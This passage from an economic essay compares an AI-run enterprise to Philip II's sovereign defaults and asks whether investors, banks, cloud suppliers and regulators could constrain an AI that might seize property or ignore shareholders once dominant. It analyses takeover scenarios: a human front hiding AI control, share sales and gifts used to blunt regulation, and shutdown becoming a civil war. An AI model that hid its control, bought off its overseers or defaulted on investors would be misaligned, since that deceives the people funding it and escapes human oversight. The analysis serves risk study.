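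Drelichman and Voth found that when the Genoese refused to move money to Philip's army in Flanders, other bankers moved it instead. About 1.25 million ducats a year reached Flanders during the boycott, slightly more than the average for the four years before it. This contradicts the view of some historians that the Genoese forced Philip to settle by refusing to move money to the army, which mutinied in 1576. But the king couldn't replace the Genoese loans.

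### When the borrower stops needing lenders

Philip might have repaid less if he had been able to save. He tried depositing money with bankers, but at least one failed to return it, and recovering money across borders was slow. Bulow and Rogoff argue in *Sovereign Debt* (1989) that a good reputation can't support lending to a small country that can save or buy insurance abroad.

Suppose a ruler borrows $100 in bad years and repays it in good ones. This year is good and the $100 is due. If the ruler repays, he can borrow $100 again in the next bad year, but will then owe it again. He could instead default, put the $100 in a foreign bank at 5% interest, and withdraw $105 when the bad year comes, owing nothing. Lenders can refuse to lend to him again, but he no longer needs their loans. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't make the first loan.

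Two bad years in a row would exhaust a defaulting country's savings, so in the full proof, in Bulow and Rogoff's 1988 working paper, the country can also buy insurance with cash in advance. At some point the payments on its debt would buy protection at least as good as its lenders provide, and the country does better to default. The proof assumes that many lenders compete and that the defaulter can keep its savings safe from them. Creditors who can punish a defaulter directly, for example by blocking its trade, can still lend, but only as much as the defaulter would lose from the punishment.

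An AI-run enterprise might start in Philip's position and end up in the ruler's. While it loses money, as OpenAI and Anthropic still do, it needs its investors' confidence to pay for chips and electricity, so cheating them would be ruinous. Once it earns more than it spends, it can save for bad years, and its reputation with investors matters less. Winning would therefore remove one of its main reasons to pay its investors.

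*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, another paper by Bulow and Rogoff, lists reasons other than a sense of moral obligation why countries repay their debts, starting with collateral and reputation. Investors could look for the same things in an AI. Chips are good collateral only while somebody can enter the data centre and take them. Moral obligation may count for more with an AI than with a king, because its developers can try to train it to keep promises. An investor who believed they had succeeded would put h well above 11%, but would have to judge whether the training had worked before the AI had ever been free to cheat.

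Direct punishment could protect investors for longer. Suppose chip makers and power companies could cost a disobedient enterprise $50 billion by cutting it off. If it owed shareholders $1 trillion, it would pay at most $50 billion to avoid the punishment, or 5 cents per dollar owed. That is worth as much to an investor as a 5% chance of full payment.

The suppliers would also have to want to punish the enterprise. The Genoese enforced their own claims, while a chip maker has little reason to lose a customer over somebody else's dividends. Nvidia is an exception because it owns shares in several of its customers. It could demand dividends on its own shares, but small shareholders would benefit only if the enterprise had to pay everyone alike. The Genoese achieved something close to this by tying their loans together. Investors in an AI could ask for similar terms, although suppliers could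 no longer put pressure on the AI once it could make its own chips.

### Why investors might pay anyway

Many investors may never make this calculation, because they assume that property law will survive. The would-be AI investor who wrote *In hindsight, the answer here was "buy NVIDIA call options"* doubts that much of what people own today would survive the arrival of superintelligence, but still thinks it sensible to make as much money as possible beforehand, since wealth could help during the transition.

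Backing an AI that could ignore its shareholders is less foolish than it sounds. The 47-cent calculation compares the stake with a dollar that keeps its value elsewhere, but such an AI could probably also ignore landlords, bondholders and bank depositors. Suppose an AI that wins honours either all property or none, with a 5% chance that it honours all.

| | AI wins and honours property (4.5%) | AI wins and honours none (85.5%) | AI loses (10%) | Average |
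|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in the enterprise | $10 | $0 | $0.20 | $0.47 |
| $1 in the bank | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0.15 |

The stake is now worth three times as much as the bank deposit. It is the better choice as long as the chance that a victorious AI honours property is above 1%, whereas before the chance had to be above 11%. Investors can ignore the outcome in which they lose everything whatever they buy. A person could still spend the dollar today, but a pension fund has to invest it somewhere.

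This argument seems the most convincing reason to expect investors to fund an AI that might never pay them. It is weaker if the AI would cheat only its own shareholders. A powerful enterprise might keep the banks and courts working because it used them, but issue itself so many new shares that existing shares became worthless. Investors who feared that would do better to keep their money in the bank.

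Backers may also not know that an AI is in charge. If a human founder signs the papers, backers will judge the shares as they would any startup's. Even an investor who suspected the truth might not worry much. Suppose the investor sees a 10% chance that an AI secretly runs the enterprise, and expects an AI to honour the shares only 5% of the time and a human-run firm always to honour them. The $1 stake is then worth about $8.17, compared with $9.02 without any suspicion.

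New laws could give investors better reasons for trust. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that without such rights, humans and powerful AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Rights would let them make many small, profitable deals over a long time, so each side would have something to lose by attacking.

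Suppose an AI could gain $100 billion by seizing what people own, but would lose trade with them worth $10 billion a year. If it discounts future income at 5% a year, that trade is worth $200 billion, so it gains more by continuing to trade. If it learns to make most of what it used to buy and the trade shrinks to $1 billion a year, the trade is worth only $20 billion, and it gains more by seizing the property.

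So contract rights would help investors most while the AI still wanted something from people. They would also let creditors sue the AI itself and seize its property, without looking for a human owner. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations and nation-states. But a court can usually seize a corporation's bank account, whereas Philip's lenders had no court to turn to. A victorious AI might have the same rights as a corporation and still be able to default, as Philip did, without a court forcing it to pay.

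### An enterprise that hardly needs backers

An enterprise that was certain to win would need little money from investors. If investors value it at $1 trillion, it can raise $10 billion by selling 1% of itself. The buyers get 1% of the votes, which is too few to protect them. It may not have to sell shares at all, because it can pay for its growth from profits, as Google does. Investors might reasonably wonder why an enterprise so sure of success was selling shares.

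Outside money makes the most difference earlier, when a firm is short of cash or near a tipping point. At that stage its dominance isn't assured, and it still depends on banks, suppliers and courts. Investors would therefore be funding a promising company under ordinary law. Whether it would honour its shares after escaping that law would seem a remote concern, so they could supply most of the money before they had any strong reason to ask about it.

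An enterprise that seems sure to win may still have reasons to seek investors. It may be sure to win only if investors keep funding it, as may be true of a leading AI lab that spends more than it earns. It may also want money to win sooner. Or it may sell shares to gain allies, since shareholders have a reason to oppose anyone who tries to stop it. In Critch's faster story, the AI-run organisations use gifts for this purpose, giving homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation.

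### Who could refuse

Even with willing investors, an AI-run enterprise would need directors, bank accounts and computing power, and any of their providers could refuse. A refusal matters most when there are few alternatives. Suppose ten banks each have an 80% chance of turning the enterprise away. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is only 11%. For three large cloud suppliers with the same odds, it is 51%. A government with the power to ban the enterprise could block it throughout its territory with a single decision.

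A board can refuse to let an AI make the main decisions, or take that power back. But checking the AI's decisions slows a firm down, and if competitors have stopped checking, shareholders may replace cautious directors. Directors who own shares also become richer as long as the AI does well. The directors in Critch's story do become worried, but by then they can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

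Banks can close an AI-run enterprise's accounts, but a person acting as its front can pass the identity checks. A bank that turns the enterprise away also loses its fees. In one version of Critch's story, human bankers can't keep up with the transactions, so some banks automate themselves and win the business of the automated firms.

Stock exchanges have more discretion than they usually exercise. Nasdaq can refuse a company that meets its ordinary listing standards if it thinks the listing would harm investors or the public. But Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange compete for large listings, and neither would want to lose a famous company to the other. An enterprise can also go without a listing for a long time, as OpenAI has.

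Cloud suppliers have a stronger hold, because an AI can't run without compute and few companies can provide enough of it. But they are among the least likely to use that hold. If Amazon or Google cut off Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its investment. A supplier that acted alone might just hand the contract to a competitor. The Genoese bankers solved a similar problem by making it costly to break ranks, but competition law might forbid cloud companies from agreeing on a boycott. An enterprise that already owned its chips and data centres could ignore a boycott anyway.

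Regulators have to worry about competition from other countries, though not about losing a customer. Critch imagines some countries loosening their rules to attract automated companies and growing quickly, until stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose influence. The companies' cheap goods also make it hard to show a court that they have harmed consumers.

Voters could push the other way by demanding a ban. In an extension of Chen's model, AI progress helps households 70% of the time and hurts them 30%. Very cautious households that can't insure themselves would give up 1% of their consumption forever to stop it. If they could buy a share in all AI capital, they would let it continue. Chen warns that the general result behind this example is wrong as stated and holds only without the risk of extinction. Still, the example suggests that an enterprise could reduce the demand for a ban by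 selling its shares widely, whether or not it meant to honour them.

Regulators would also find it easiest to stop an AI-run enterprise while it was small, but at that stage it would look like any other successful startup and they would have little evidence against it. In the version of Critch's story in which banks automate, governments eventually consider a shutdown, but find it would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.
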